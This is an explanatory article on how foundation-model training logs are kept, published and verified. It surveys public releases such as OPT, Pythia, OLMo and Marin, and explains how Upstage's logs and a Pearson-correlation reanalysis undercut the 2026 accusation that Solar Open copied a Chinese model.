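# Publishing and verifying the training records of foundation models

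## What is a training log, and what does it mean to publish all of it?

A training log is the time-stamped record that a developer keeps while training an AI model. It records the model's error over time, the settings in use, crashes and restarts, interim test scores and hardware readings. Engineers keep it mainly so that they can notice quickly when an expensive run goes wrong. Outsiders can use it to learn how a model was made, because the finished model shows little of this and few other documents address it. In January 2026 the South Korean company Upstage opened its logs to answer an accusation that its model, Solar Open 100B, was a copy of a Chinese one.

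Solar Open is a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that a developer trains on very broad data and then adapts to many tasks. Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) gives the model's main training figures, which indicate how large a training record can get.

### How training works

A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, together with a fixed procedure, called the architecture, for combining them with input text. Solar Open, for example, has 102.6 billion weights. A developer that trains a model from scratch first sets the weights to random numbers (random initialization). Everything the model can do later comes from adjusting those numbers.

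Training adjusts the model's weights in a loop. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and feeds the model a batch of them. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1/4 has a loss of 1.39. Solar Open's vocabulary has 196,608 tokens, so a model that gives them all the same probability has a loss of ln(196,608), or about 12.2. A run from random weights should start near that value, while a run from already trained weights would normally start far lower.

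Next the software computes the gradient: for each weight, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved a little. An optimizer turns the gradient into new weights. The simplest rule is

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

where the learning rate sets the size of the step. Most large runs use some version of Adam, an optimizer that keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares, and scales each step by them. These averages matter for anyone who wants to repeat part of a run. According to *LLMTailor* (2026), a paper on cheaper ways of saving training state, the model's updates can turn noisy or spike when engineers resume a run without them.

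Each pass through the training loop is called a step. For most of its run, Upstage used batches of 13,440 sequences of about 4,000 tokens, or about 55 million tokens per step. Using 480 GPUs (the processors that do the arithmetic), it trained on 19.7 trillion tokens, which works out to roughly 358,000 steps. Engineers periodically save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that they can resume from it after a crash instead of starting over.

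All of that is pretraining. Upstage then trained the model on 1.15 trillion tokens of more specialized text, about 80 percent of it synthetic, in a stage that developers call mid-training. Post-training came last. It started with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples, followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and the training process rewards the good ones. Each stage starts from a checkpoint from the previous stage and produces its own log.

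### What goes into the log

The loss curve is the most familiar part of a training log. Engineers also watch the gradient norm, which measures the overall size of the gradient, because it tends to jump when the loss does. *LLM360 K2* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes many such jumps in the training of K2 Diamond, a 65-billion-parameter model. Most did no harm because the team capped the size of the gradient. A few lasted more than 100 steps and damaged the model, so the team went back to an earlier checkpoint and resumed training in a way that avoided the jump. The team recorded two major incidents of this kind and also published the checkpoints from the abandoned stretches of training.

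The log also holds the learning rate at each step, which can depart from the plan. The Allen Institute for AI trained its Olmo 3 models on a schedule that lowers the rate gradually over the whole dataset. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) explains that the team stretched the second half of that schedule for the 7-billion-parameter model and cut the schedule short for the 32-billion-parameter one, at 5.5 trillion tokens out of a planned 5.93 trillion. The larger model therefore finished at a rate of 6.21 × 10⁻⁵ instead of the planned 6 × 10⁻⁵. The log records this tiny difference, which a configuration file from the first day would miss.

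Data order is harder to capture. A random seed, the starting number for a pseudo-random generator, usually fixes both the initial weights and the shuffling of the data, so it belongs in the record. The seed would not be enough for Solar Open, because Upstage filtered documents inside the data-loading software during training, with thresholds that it tightened from phase to phase. An outsider with a list of Upstage's datasets would also need the filters, their thresholds and the order in which the loader delivered the remaining documents to work out which ones the model saw. Liu and colleagues took a more direct approach and split the training data into numbered chunks, one for each checkpoint.

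Naming the training framework is not always enough to identify the version of the code that ran. Upstage built on TorchTitan, a public framework, but its engineers also patched a compiler by hand and changed other components to get brand-new Nvidia B200 chips working.

A training log also records crashes. Meta's engineers trained OPT-175B on 992 GPUs, and over two months hardware failures forced them to restart the run by hand at least 35 times. *OPT* (2022) puts the number of additional automatic restarts at more than 70. *L4* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 428 failed training jobs on a large cloud company's platform and found that 74.1 percent of the failures happened during the training loop, with hardware faults the most common cause. After each crash the job resumes from the last checkpoint, so some steps appear in the log twice. A log that showed no interruptions in a run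 on hundreds of GPUs would be suspicious.

Hardware readings take up most of the space in a training log. Each machine writes its own messages about network ports, memory errors and storage, and Jiang and colleagues put the raw output of one large job at several terabytes a day. Power readings can show how busy the GPUs were. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured the power draw of every GPU at sub-second intervals during the development of Olmo 3. In reinforcement learning, the GPUs that generated answers drew about 600 watts each, while those that updated the weights drew 130 to 220 because they sat idle about three quarters of the time. Even the developer's own copy of these readings can be incomplete, because a machine's logs often become unreachable when it fails.

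Finally, developers test the model as it trains. Upstage plotted Solar Open's scores on three standard benchmarks against the number of tokens it had trained on, with separate lines for English and Korean.

### Four levels of disclosure

A developer that wants to publish some of this can stop at very different points.

A developer can publish its training curves as images. Upstage's benchmark chart is an example, with lines smoothed for clarity, according to its caption. A reader can check whether a loss curve starts at a plausible height, has the spikes and breaks that real runs have, and ends where the developer claims, but cannot recompute anything. Nothing ties the image to the released weights, and drawing a convincing one takes almost no effort.

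A downloadable log gives the reader the numbers behind the curves at each step, so the reader can check whether they are consistent. Upstage gives a final speed of 7,200 tokens per second, which only makes sense as a figure per GPU. Across 480 GPUs that is about 3.5 million tokens per second, and at that speed 19.7 trillion tokens take 66 days. This is consistent with the company's plan of three months, which leaves room for slower periods and crashes. With time stamps for every step, an outsider could run the same check day by day. Forging a log with consistent numbers would take more work than drawing a curve, but a competent team could do it. The log also has no firm link to the model. For example, *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that the public can get the recipes, evaluation outputs and interactive training curves for a set of 48 smaller runs, but the weights were not cleared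 for release, so anyone who wants to test those curves has to train the models again.

A log with intermediate checkpoints closes part of that gap. An outsider can load the checkpoint from step 50,000, for example, run it on some text and check whether the loss is close to the logged value. The outsider can also measure how far the weights moved between consecutive checkpoints and follow a model from stage to stage. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes how the developers of the Swiss model Apertus released one repository per post-training stage for this purpose. How much an outsider can verify depends on how many checkpoints there are and when in training they were saved. Aether-7B, a Korean model, comes with intermediate checkpoints from steps 110,000, 115,000 and 162,000, and what *Placement Is Free, Composition Is Not* (2026) lists as a complete training log. An outsider can use these checkpoints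 to study late training, but not to check whether the run began from random weights, because none of them comes from near the beginning.

The most demanding option is a training transcript that someone else can replay. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines this as the training data in a known order, the code and settings needed to reproduce the process (including random seeds), and the series of checkpoints. A verifier, the third party that checks the developer's claims, can retrain from one checkpoint to the next and compare the result with the developer's. The checkpoints must therefore contain more than weights. *FastPersist* (2024), a paper on saving checkpoints faster, lists the optimizer's averages, the position in the data and the learning-rate schedule among the contents of a full checkpoint. Small hardware-level variations mean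 that no two runs end in exactly the same weights, so the verifier looks for a close match. The protocol that Choi and colleagues propose does not extend to reinforcement learning, where the training data does not exist until the model generates it. A developer that provides a replayable transcript of pretraining may therefore have nothing equivalent for the last stage of training.

### How much storage a replayable record needs

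Upstage released Solar Open in bfloat16, a number format that takes 2 bytes per weight. A checkpoint with weights alone is therefore 102.6 billion × 2 bytes, or about 205 GB. (Only 12 billion weights are active for any one token, but a checkpoint has to store all of them.)

A checkpoint for replay is about seven times larger. Training in mixed precision typically keeps a 2-byte working copy of each weight, a 4-byte master copy and Adam's two averages at 4 bytes each. That adds up to 14 bytes per weight, or 1.44 TB for Solar Open. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, closely matches this estimate. Its full checkpoint from step 95,000 takes up 2.51 TB in BigScience's *bloom-optimizer-states*, a little over 14 bytes per weight. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* gives 2.3 TB for the same kind of checkpoint, probably because one figure uses binary units and the other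 decimal. Solar Open's actual figure may differ somewhat from the estimate because Upstage mixed 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic in pretraining.

The total then depends on how often the developer saves:

| Checkpoints kept | Spacing | Weights only | With optimizer state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | – | 205 GB | 1.4 TB |
| 360 | about 1,000 steps | 74 TB | 520 TB |
| 10,000 | about 36 steps | 2.1 PB | 14 PB |
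| 358,000 | every step | 73 PB | 510 PB |

The items in the bottom rows would take far more storage than anything else in the transcript. A hundred measurements per step, at 8 bytes each, would take less than 300 MB for the entire run. The full sequence of training tokens, at 4 bytes per token, would take about 79 TB.

Saving 10,000 checkpoints would take an excessive amount of storage, but more checkpoints mean shorter segments for a verifier to repeat. At Upstage's final speed, a step takes about 16 seconds. With 10,000 checkpoints, a verifier with the same 480 GPUs could repeat a 36-step segment in under ten minutes. With 360 checkpoints, each segment would take more than four hours. Real projects save closer to the smaller number. Liu and colleagues saved 360 checkpoints in the main stage of K2 Diamond's pretraining and had uploaded only 120 of them when they wrote their report, because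 they lacked storage. Their cluster had 411 TB of disk in total, too little to hold 360 full checkpoints of a model the size of Solar Open.

### Why "full" is ambiguous

Even if a developer published every byte from its final run, most of the work would still be missing. Morrison and colleagues counted 8.34 million GPU-hours in the training and development of the Olmo 3 family, of which 82.2 percent went into experiments, comparisons of settings and failed runs. That share was 68.5 percent in pretraining and above 91 percent in every post-training stage. They also cite an estimate, based on the financial disclosures of three major AI companies, that final runs take only 10 to 23 percent of research computing. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) reports that 13 percent of the runs in the development of the speech model Moshi used nearly 90 percent of the computation, and that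 failed runs were ten times as frequent as ablations, the experiments in which researchers change one component to see what it contributes.

Many abandoned experiments are irrelevant to someone who wants to know where the released model came from. A crashed test that nobody built on has no effect on the weights, and publishing thousands of such logs would make the useful ones harder to find. But some side runs do affect the released model. Upstage used a 10-billion-parameter prototype to help choose Solar Open's architecture, and it added successful answers from preliminary reinforcement-learning runs to the supervised fine-tuning data. The log of the final fine-tuning run would show that these answers were used, but not which model wrote them.

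A final run may consist of several runs. For the mid-training of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the team trained two copies in parallel on 100 billion tokens each and then merged them, so no single loss curve ends at the weights used in the next stage. In supervised fine-tuning, the team tried four learning rates side by side. After the first release, it continued its best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days to make Olmo 3.1 Think. Because runs can branch and merge in this way, the record has to show which ones led to which.

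Human decisions are the easiest part of a training log to lose. When the loss of OPT-175B diverged, Meta's engineers lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. An automatic log records the restart and the new setting, but it includes the reason only if somebody writes it down, as Meta's team did in a logbook that it later released. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), a report on a 120-billion-parameter model, distinguishes between the released weights, the released code and "internal evidence", which consists of saved logs, checkpoints and records of training sessions. A user can follow the same steps with the code to build a model, but needs the internal evidence to establish how the developer's own checkpoints were produced.

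Developers also use "complete" to mean different things. The "complete model flow" in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) includes checkpoints from every major stage, configurations, data mixtures, code and evaluation protocols, but not a training log. Aether's "complete" release has the log and three intermediate checkpoints. The Foundation Model Transparency Index grades developers on what they disclose, but its criterion for code, reproduced in *What Carries Forward?* (2026), does not require the released code to match the code the developer used internally. That is reasonable if the aim is to let others train models, but it does not help establish what happened in a particular run. Anyone who asks for "the full log" would do better to specify which runs, stages and kinds of file they want.

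### Disclosure, traceability, verification and accountability

People often run these four ideas together, and a developer can achieve one without the others.

Disclosure means that the developer gives information to the public or to a chosen recipient. Traceability is the ability to follow a finished model back through its checkpoints, data and earlier models to its start. It depends more on the links between these items than on how much is published, so a developer can disclose a great deal and still leave the model untraceable. For instance, it might publish detailed curves and recipes but no checkpoints, or omit the merge that joined two runs.

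Verification means that someone other than the developer tests whether the record is true. It does not require publication, and Choi and colleagues assume a verifier that receives the data, code and weights in confidence. A developer can also put everything online and easily end up with nobody using the GPU time needed to check it. An open release makes verification possible and may deter crude lies, but readers still have to take the developer's word for the record until someone tests it.

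Accountability also requires a person or body able to judge the record and the power to impose a consequence. Judging the record takes expertise. Of the failures that Jiang and colleagues studied, 89.9 percent required detailed manual analysis of the logs to resolve, even though the engineers were diagnosing crashes on their own platform and no one was trying to deceive them. Readers of a public dashboard can impose a consequence by complaining, which may hurt a company's reputation, while a government that supplies the GPUs can stop supplying them.

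## Who publishes training logs, and what have readers learned from them?

Most developers that publish training logs are research groups that do not sell access to their models. The practice goes back at least to 2022, when Meta released a logbook for OPT-175B, and by late 2026 a developer had published logs for a model with 535 billion parameters. These developers publish very different things, so what an outsider can check varies a lot by model.

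### The early releases

Meta's engineers kept a logbook while they trained OPT-175B, and much of what they dealt with was broken hardware. Whenever they restarted the run by hand, they first ran diagnostic tests to find suspect machines. According to *OPT*, they cycled more than 100 machines out of the cluster in two months and restarted the run by hand 35 times. The team estimated from the difference between these two numbers that there were also over 70 automatic restarts. The logbook also covers smaller adjustments. For example, the engineers lowered the cap on the gradient norm from 1.0 to 0.3 early in training, and the paper cites the logbook for the details.

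Few developers followed Meta's example. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of multilingual models, notes that earlier projects released complete logbooks only "on rare occasions" and cites Meta's in a footnote.

BigScience, the research collaboration behind BLOOM, published a full checkpoint from step 95,000 that includes the optimizer state, so a team with enough hardware can continue the training from there. This was unusual. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) remarks that open models "rarely provide optimizer states". To test how much this matters, the researchers continued training a 405-million-parameter model on 40 billion tokens, once with the old optimizer state and once without it. The two runs differed slightly at first and ended at similar losses. Someone who only wants to train an open model further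 can therefore probably do without the optimizer state, but a verifier who wants to reproduce the very next checkpoint needs it.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released its Pythia models in 2023 so that others could study training. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) gives the schedule of Pythia's 154 public checkpoints: step 0, then steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. Readers can therefore inspect the untrained weights and the first updates.

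Pythia's loss logs are patchier, and the two smallest models have none. The curve for the 410-million-parameter model comes from two runs and the one for the 1-billion-parameter model from three, so a reader has to splice them. Where the two logs of the 410-million model overlap, the losses differ by up to 0.019. For the 1-billion model, overlaps of 49 steps agree to within 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, about the rounding error of the number format. The same measurements may appear twice, although a perfectly repeatable restart would produce the same agreement.

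LLM360, the project behind K2 Diamond, linked each checkpoint to its own chunk of training text. Its hardware trouble resembled Meta's. Liu and colleagues had problems almost every week and kept four spare machines alongside the 60 in use so they could restart quickly.

### What developers publish now

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has one of the fullest public records of any regular developer. For OLMo 2, it released the training data, code, logs and thousands of intermediate checkpoints. Ettinger and colleagues released the same kinds of material with Olmo 3 in November 2025. On 30 November 2026, Ai2 added Olmicro, a suite of five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters that share an architecture and a recipe. Ai2 presents it as a modern counterpart to Pythia. The release includes checkpoints, code, logs and evaluation results, as well as shorter architecture experiments of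 a kind that developers usually leave out.

Marin, a project that began at Stanford in 2024, publishes its work as it happens. All its full-time engineers now work for the non-profit Open Athena. Kilaru and Hall (2025), in *Stanford’s Marin foundation model*, call it an "open lab". Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* lists experiments, often with a one-line conclusion, and links to discussions on GitHub and plots on Weights & Biases (a service that records training metrics).

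Marin's largest run so far is a model with 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for any one token. Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026) links to a live dashboard and to a GitHub page that documents the architecture, data and predicted loss. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) explains that the team based its public forecast on runs 300 times smaller. Pretraining ended on 5 November 2026 after 18 trillion tokens, or about 390,000 steps of 46.1 million tokens each. Dial's *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (2026) plots the training loss at every logged step and marks where the team changed the data mixture or the length of the text sequences. A developer inventing such a record afterwards would have to make it match a forecast and a live dashboard that other people had already seen.

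Even Marin's records have gaps. *Tootsie 8B dessert v1 ("zircon-badger")*, Marin's report on one stage of an earlier model, includes panels that readers cannot see because the runs belong to a private project. The volume of material is also a problem. Feuer (2026) writes in *Post-Training in the Open* that all the information needed to reproduce Snowball, a 67-billion-parameter model, is public on GitHub and Discord, a chat service. Open Athena advises newcomers to start with a command-line tool that answers questions about the project's records.

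The Swiss developers of Apertus focus more on the data and the lineage. *Apertus 1.5* lists training and evaluation code, an inventory of how data entered the pipeline, and reproducible versions of every dataset used, all available to download. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a release that includes a public data mixture and training configurations. Those two items alone would let another team train a similar model, but not see how the original run progressed.

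Several newer releases are larger or more complete. In September 2026 the Abu Dhabi institute IFM released K2 Horizon, six models with up to 375 billion parameters. Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* lists weights, training data, code and intermediate checkpoints as part of the release. OpenEuroLLM, an EU-funded consortium, released Prelude 9B on 3 December. Faisal (2026), in *Europe's OpenEuroLLM Releases Prelude 9B, Its First Fully Open AI Model*, reports that the download includes the Weights & Biases logs and checkpoints from before and after annealing, the final phase of training, in which the learning rate falls. The consortium is also publishing checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter model during training.

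*OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a training run that its developers designed to be replayed. They use arithmetic that gives identical bits on different hardware, and a data stream that depends only on the random seed and the list of data files. An auditor with a single device can then rebuild the batches the cluster used at a given step.

The table places the main releases on the four levels of disclosure, from curves published as images up to a replayable transcript. The last column is based only on the items listed, so a developer that published more elsewhere would rank higher than shown.

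| Release | Material for outsiders | Level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OPT-175B, 2022 | Logbook of problems and decisions; loss curve as a figure | Images, plus a written log |
| BLOOM, 2022 | Full checkpoint from step 95,000 with optimizer state | Checkpoint |
| Pythia, 2023 | 154 checkpoints per model, from step 0; configurations; loss logs except for the two smallest | Log with checkpoints |
| K2 Diamond, 2025 | 120 of 360 checkpoints at the time of the report; a data chunk for each | Log with checkpoints |
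| OLMo 2, from 2024 | Data, code, logs, thousands of checkpoints; optimizer state and data order for some runs | Close to a transcript |
| Olmo 3, 2025 | Data, code, logs, intermediate checkpoints | Log with checkpoints |
| Apertus 1.5, 2026 | Dataset versions, code, one repository per post-training stage | Checkpoints by stage |
| K2 Horizon, 2026 | Data, code, intermediate checkpoints | Checkpoints |
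| Marin 535B, 2026 | Live loss log, code, data recipe, forecast, experiment discussions; checkpoints as a project policy | Log with checkpoints |
| Olmicro, 2026 | Code, logs, evaluations, checkpoints throughout training, side experiments | Log with checkpoints |
| Prelude 9B, 2026 | Data, code, logs, checkpoints around annealing | Log with a few checkpoints |
| OPEN-1B, 2026 | Seeded data stream and bit-identical arithmetic | Transcript by design |

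### What readers have learned

The training record of Marin's 32-billion-parameter model shows problems that can't be seen in the finished model. Marin began with a Llama 3-style architecture, and the loss spiked far more often than in the team's earlier 8-billion-parameter run. At step 56,400, the engineers lowered the cap on the gradient norm from 1.0 to 0.2. At about step 72,200, they also began to clip updates whose size was more than two standard deviations above the recent average, but then accidentally turned this off for a few thousand steps. By step 80,000, the spikes had become unavoidable.

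The team then tried three repairs from the checkpoint at step 80,000. Rebuilding the optimizer's state helped for only a few thousand steps, and switching to another optimizer, Muon, also failed. The third repair was to add QK-Norm, which rescales some of the quantities inside the model's attention layers. The engineers did this by moving the weights into the Qwen3 architecture, which includes QK-Norm. The loss recovered within about 10 billion tokens and the spikes disappeared. One run is not much evidence about large models in general, but the three repairs can be compared fairly well because they started from the same checkpoint.

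Because Marin changed to the Qwen3 architecture, someone who saw only the finished model might suspect that its weights came from Qwen. The log shows that they came from 80,000 steps of Marin's own training.

Marin's loss curve also exposed a flaw in how the software shuffled the data. Near step 190,000 the training loss moved to a new level and stayed there, although nobody had changed the data mixture and the loss on held-out text was steady. The software picked its examples with the rule

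p(x) = (a × x + b) mod N

where x is a position in the training order, N is the number of data blocks, and a and b are fixed numbers. The rule uses every block exactly once. But if a is very small or very large, blocks that sit next to each other in the dataset stay close together in training, and the model gets long stretches of similar text. The team went back to step 160,000 and repeated the last 32,000 steps with a better shuffle, and the shift did not return.

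A cached file had also put test questions from GSM8K, a set of school math problems, into the abandoned attempt's training data. Contamination normally raises a score, but this model scored about 22 points below the weakest rival model. The team's explanation is that the leaked questions were in a different format, so the test's standard format did not match what the model had trained on. After the restart, the GSM8K score rose from 54.7 to 69.1, and the score on HumanEval, a coding test, rose from 29.3 to 42.7. The shuffle's share of these gains is hard to determine because the engineers replaced the math data at the same time and added more code at about step 174,000. The official total of 6.437 trillion tokens excludes the 1.07 trillion used in the failed attempt.

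Side experiments can also be informative. Before the 535-billion-parameter run, Dial's team trained small models with different learning rates for the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token. At the normal rate, the largest gradient spike was about 6 times the median. At 1.2 times that rate it was about 60 times the median, and at 1.4 times the normal rate, about 700 times. The team changed how it trained the embeddings before launch. It also found a numerical fault that appeared about once in 10,000 steps, and in only about one run in ten, so a reader of a single final log could easily miss it.

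Outsiders have also used Ai2's checkpoints to run experiments that would otherwise require training a model from scratch. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) resumed training a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model from step 925,000, with its optimizer state, learning-rate schedule and original data stream. It mixed in specialist documents for 100 steps to study how a model learns new facts under real pretraining conditions and not only in fine-tuning.

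*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) is about how to tell whether a model saw a particular text in training. The researchers repeated the second stage of pretraining for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. They replaced selected chunks with passages of their own and kept the other chunks in Ai2's order. They therefore knew which passages the model had seen and when. Nobody could establish this from the finished weights alone.

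### Has any outsider repeated a published run?

There seems to be no published case of an outsider replaying the training between two checkpoints of a large model and arriving at the second. The OLMo 2 membership study had a set-up close to such a replay. Its researchers started from Ai2's own checkpoint and changed only minor configuration settings, such as file paths and how often to save. But they deliberately altered the data, so their runs could not end at Ai2's weights.

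*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports the nearest thing to a match in an appendix. The researchers retrained a 150-million-parameter model from DataDecide, a suite of small models that Ai2 made to compare datasets. Ai2 released the checkpoints without the training settings, so the researchers recovered the settings from Ai2's scripts. They checked the random initialization before training. The other seeds they tried matched the released run only in the normalization weights, which start at 1 for every seed. This is good evidence that they had the right starting point.

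They had predicted that their loss would differ from Ai2's only by hardware noise. They wanted to set the tolerance from repeated evaluations of one checkpoint, but Ai2 had never evaluated a checkpoint twice, so they used 1 percent. Some gaps were larger. To find out why, they trained a second copy for 7,500 steps with the same seed, code and settings. Their two runs differed from each other by about as much as the first differed from Ai2's, so I think the first run matched Ai2's even though it failed the 1 percent test.

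 The comparison is still weaker than a true replay, because the model was small and the researchers compared losses, not weights.

Better software may make exact matches more common. Hall, Zhou and Liang (2023) claim in *Levanter* that their framework, which Marin later used, always gives the same result from the same configuration, bit for bit, even after an interruption. A verifier would still need the exact configuration at every step. In the 32-billion-parameter run, that includes two moves between groups of chips and two changes of batch size in the first 21,010 steps.

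### Why these developers publish, and why others may not

The training record is a large part of what Ai2 and Marin produce. Heineman (2026), in *A tour of data, eval, and scaling language models with Olmo*, says that Ai2 builds fully open models to speed up research, and that their uses include studies of how models gain and forget knowledge. Ai2 also says it does not aim to make a profit. Marin runs on donated computing, first from Google and now through a grant from the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori. Openness also brings Marin free advice from outsiders. When the loss of its 32-billion-parameter model began to spike, their opinions ranged from "acceptable" to "doomed", and one tip led the team to copy a safeguard from OLMo.

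Other developers publish for national or commercial reasons. IFM's founder, Eric Xing, told Reuters that he wanted to show policymakers that open models can perform competitively, and the release is part of the United Arab Emirates' effort to become an AI hub. OpenEuroLLM wants a European alternative to American and Chinese models. AMD developed Instella-MoE and earns money when others use its chips, and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* stresses that others can reproduce the model on them.

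If a company that sells access to its model published its training log, competitors would learn which settings worked and which expensive mistakes to avoid. This is the core of the trade-secret objection. Marin gives away less of an advantage, since Feuer puts Snowball nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. Dial argues that a model meant to approach the frontier loses value gradually as its quality drops, while one meant to be users' first choice is worth little unless it matches the best available. A company selling the second kind of model could lose a lot of business by giving up a lead of a few months.

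Even a company that is willing to publish may be unable to share its data. Feuer notes that some newer laboratories buy closed datasets from brokers, and they may have no right to pass them on. Publishing can also be embarrassing. Marin could admit to training on test questions without much harm, but the same admission might seriously harm a company that is raising money.

A small team can keep a detailed training record. Marin had ten full-time staff when it launched its 535-billion-parameter run, and it streamed the metrics from the start. A commercial developer with a much larger staff could keep an equally detailed record, even if it never published any of it.

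## What did Upstage's logs show when it was accused of copying a Chinese model?

The training curves that Upstage showed in public in January 2026 looked like those of a model trained from random weights. The accusation of copying was already in doubt by then, because the statistic behind it is high for almost any two large language models.

### From the accusation to the apology

On 30 December 2025, Upstage presented Solar Open at the first showcase of a government project to build Korean foundation models. It also put the weights on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to Dong-Ilbo's *위기에 더욱 빛난 ‘업스테이지’, 표절 의혹의 전말과 시사점에 대하여* (2026), Reddit users soon claimed that Upstage had copied and renamed code from GLM, a family of models by the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

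Ko Seok-hyeon, chief executive of the start-up Sionic AI, then made a more serious claim, about the weights. He wrote on LinkedIn that a taxpayer-funded project had received what looked like a fine-tuned copy of a Chinese model, and he published a report on GitHub comparing Solar Open with Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air. Dong-A Ilbo dates his post to 31 December, but most other outlets give 1 January, and ZDNet Korea's *뿔난 업스테이지, '솔라 오픈 100B' 中 모델 파생 의혹에 공개 검증 '맞불'* puts the GitHub report at about 1 p.m. that day.

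Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, denied the claim on Facebook two hours later. He invited Ko, government officials and anyone else from the industry to examine the model's development at 3 p.m. the next day, and promised to open all the intermediate checkpoints and the company's Weights & Biases records. He had reason to hurry because the government was about to evaluate the project's five teams and eliminate one.

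Ko began to back down before the session started. In a second post, on 2 January, he set the technical similarity aside and asked whether a national AI project should rely on Chinese code at all, according to ZDNet Korea's *업스테이지 中 모델 도용 논란 가열…'국대 AI' 검증 기준 시험대*. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations* notes that he also deleted his report.

About 70 people attended, and about 2,000 watched the livestream at its peak, according to Digital Today. It says the session was held at Upstage's Gangnam office, while Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* says it was held at the Korea Science and Technology Center, also in Gangnam.

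The two reports also differ on the date of Ko's apology. Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention* gives 2 January and quotes him conceding that the cosine similarity of layer values alone cannot establish shared weights. Asia Business Daily gives 3 January and quotes a different passage, in which he says he went public before cross-checking his findings because the model was a matter of national interest. The dates and quotations may differ because he posted twice.

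### Why a score of 96.8 percent meant so little

Ko compared the models' LayerNorm parameters. At several points in a language model, a normalization layer rescales the numbers passing through it to a standard size and multiplies each one by its own learned factor, called a gain. Solar Open has two lists of 4,096 gains in each of its 48 layers. Engineers usually start every gain at 1, and most gains stay positive throughout training.

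His measure was cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers, a and b:

cos(a, b) = Σaᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

A score of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. Most reports give Ko's figure as 96.8 percent, but Dong-A Ilbo gives 0.989 and says he expected only about 0.38 from two independent models with similar structures.

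The trouble is that positive numbers clustered around a common value always point in nearly the same direction. Suppose that both lists have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of s, and that their ups and downs are unrelated. The average of aᵢbᵢ is then about 1, because the deviations cancel out. The average of aᵢ² is 1 + s², and so is the average of bᵢ². The similarity is therefore

cos(a, b) ≈ 1 / (1 + s²)

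Two unrelated models can score 96.8 percent if the standard deviation s is about 0.18. The mean does not have to be 1. Multiplying a list by a constant leaves the angle unchanged, so the score depends on the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean. Two unrelated lists would score 0.38 only if that ratio were about 1.3, which is far too much spread for gains that stay positive and fairly close together.

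Cosine similarity can be high even when two patterns are opposite. The lists (1.2, 0.8, 1.0) and (0.8, 1.2, 1.0) vary in exactly opposite directions around their mean, but their similarity is 0.95.

Pearson correlation removes this effect by subtracting each list's mean before it compares them:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / (√Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × √Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²)

Here ā and b̄ are the two means. For the two short lists above, r is −1. Substituting r into the earlier calculation gives a cosine similarity of (1 + rs²)/(1 + s²). When s is 0.18, increasing r from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect match) raises the score only from about 0.97 to 1. Two unrelated models would therefore score about the same as Ko's 96.8 percent.

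Other people saw the problem within a day. Park's (박) Herald Business article *“국가대표 AI 업스테이지 중국 표절” 주장…업스테이지 대표 “전 과정 공개” 반박* describes a rebuttal on GitHub in which Ko's method also showed more than 90 percent similarity between GLM and Phi, a Microsoft model with no part in the dispute. Digital Today reports that Kevin Ko, a machine-learning researcher at the Korean internet company Kakao, also concluded that Solar Open did not derive from GLM. Kyunghyun Cho, a professor at New York University, pointed out that developers initialize normalization layers in much the same way, and recommended Pearson correlation.

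Lim Sung-bin, a statistician at Korea University, suggested looking at the variance of the parameters and the absolute differences between them. He told Kukmin Ilbo reporter Shim (심) that a high cosine similarity would be more suspicious if the parameters varied widely, especially if the outliers were in the same positions in both models (*업스테이지 ‘중국 AI 모델 복사’ 주장에 “검증하겠다”*).

### What a better comparison found

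The most thorough correction came from Sionic AI, the accuser's own company. Its *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* repeats the comparison with Pearson correlation and adds two controls. The first, INTELLECT-3, shows how a real derivative scores, because another developer made it by fine-tuning GLM-4.5-Air. The second, Phi-3.5-MoE, has no known connection to either model.

| Pair | Relationship | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation |
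| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | Disputed | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3 | Fine-tuned derivative | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and Solar Open | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and GLM-4.5-Air | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Solar Open is less similar to GLM than Phi is by Ko's original measure, and it looks like any other independent model by the better measure.

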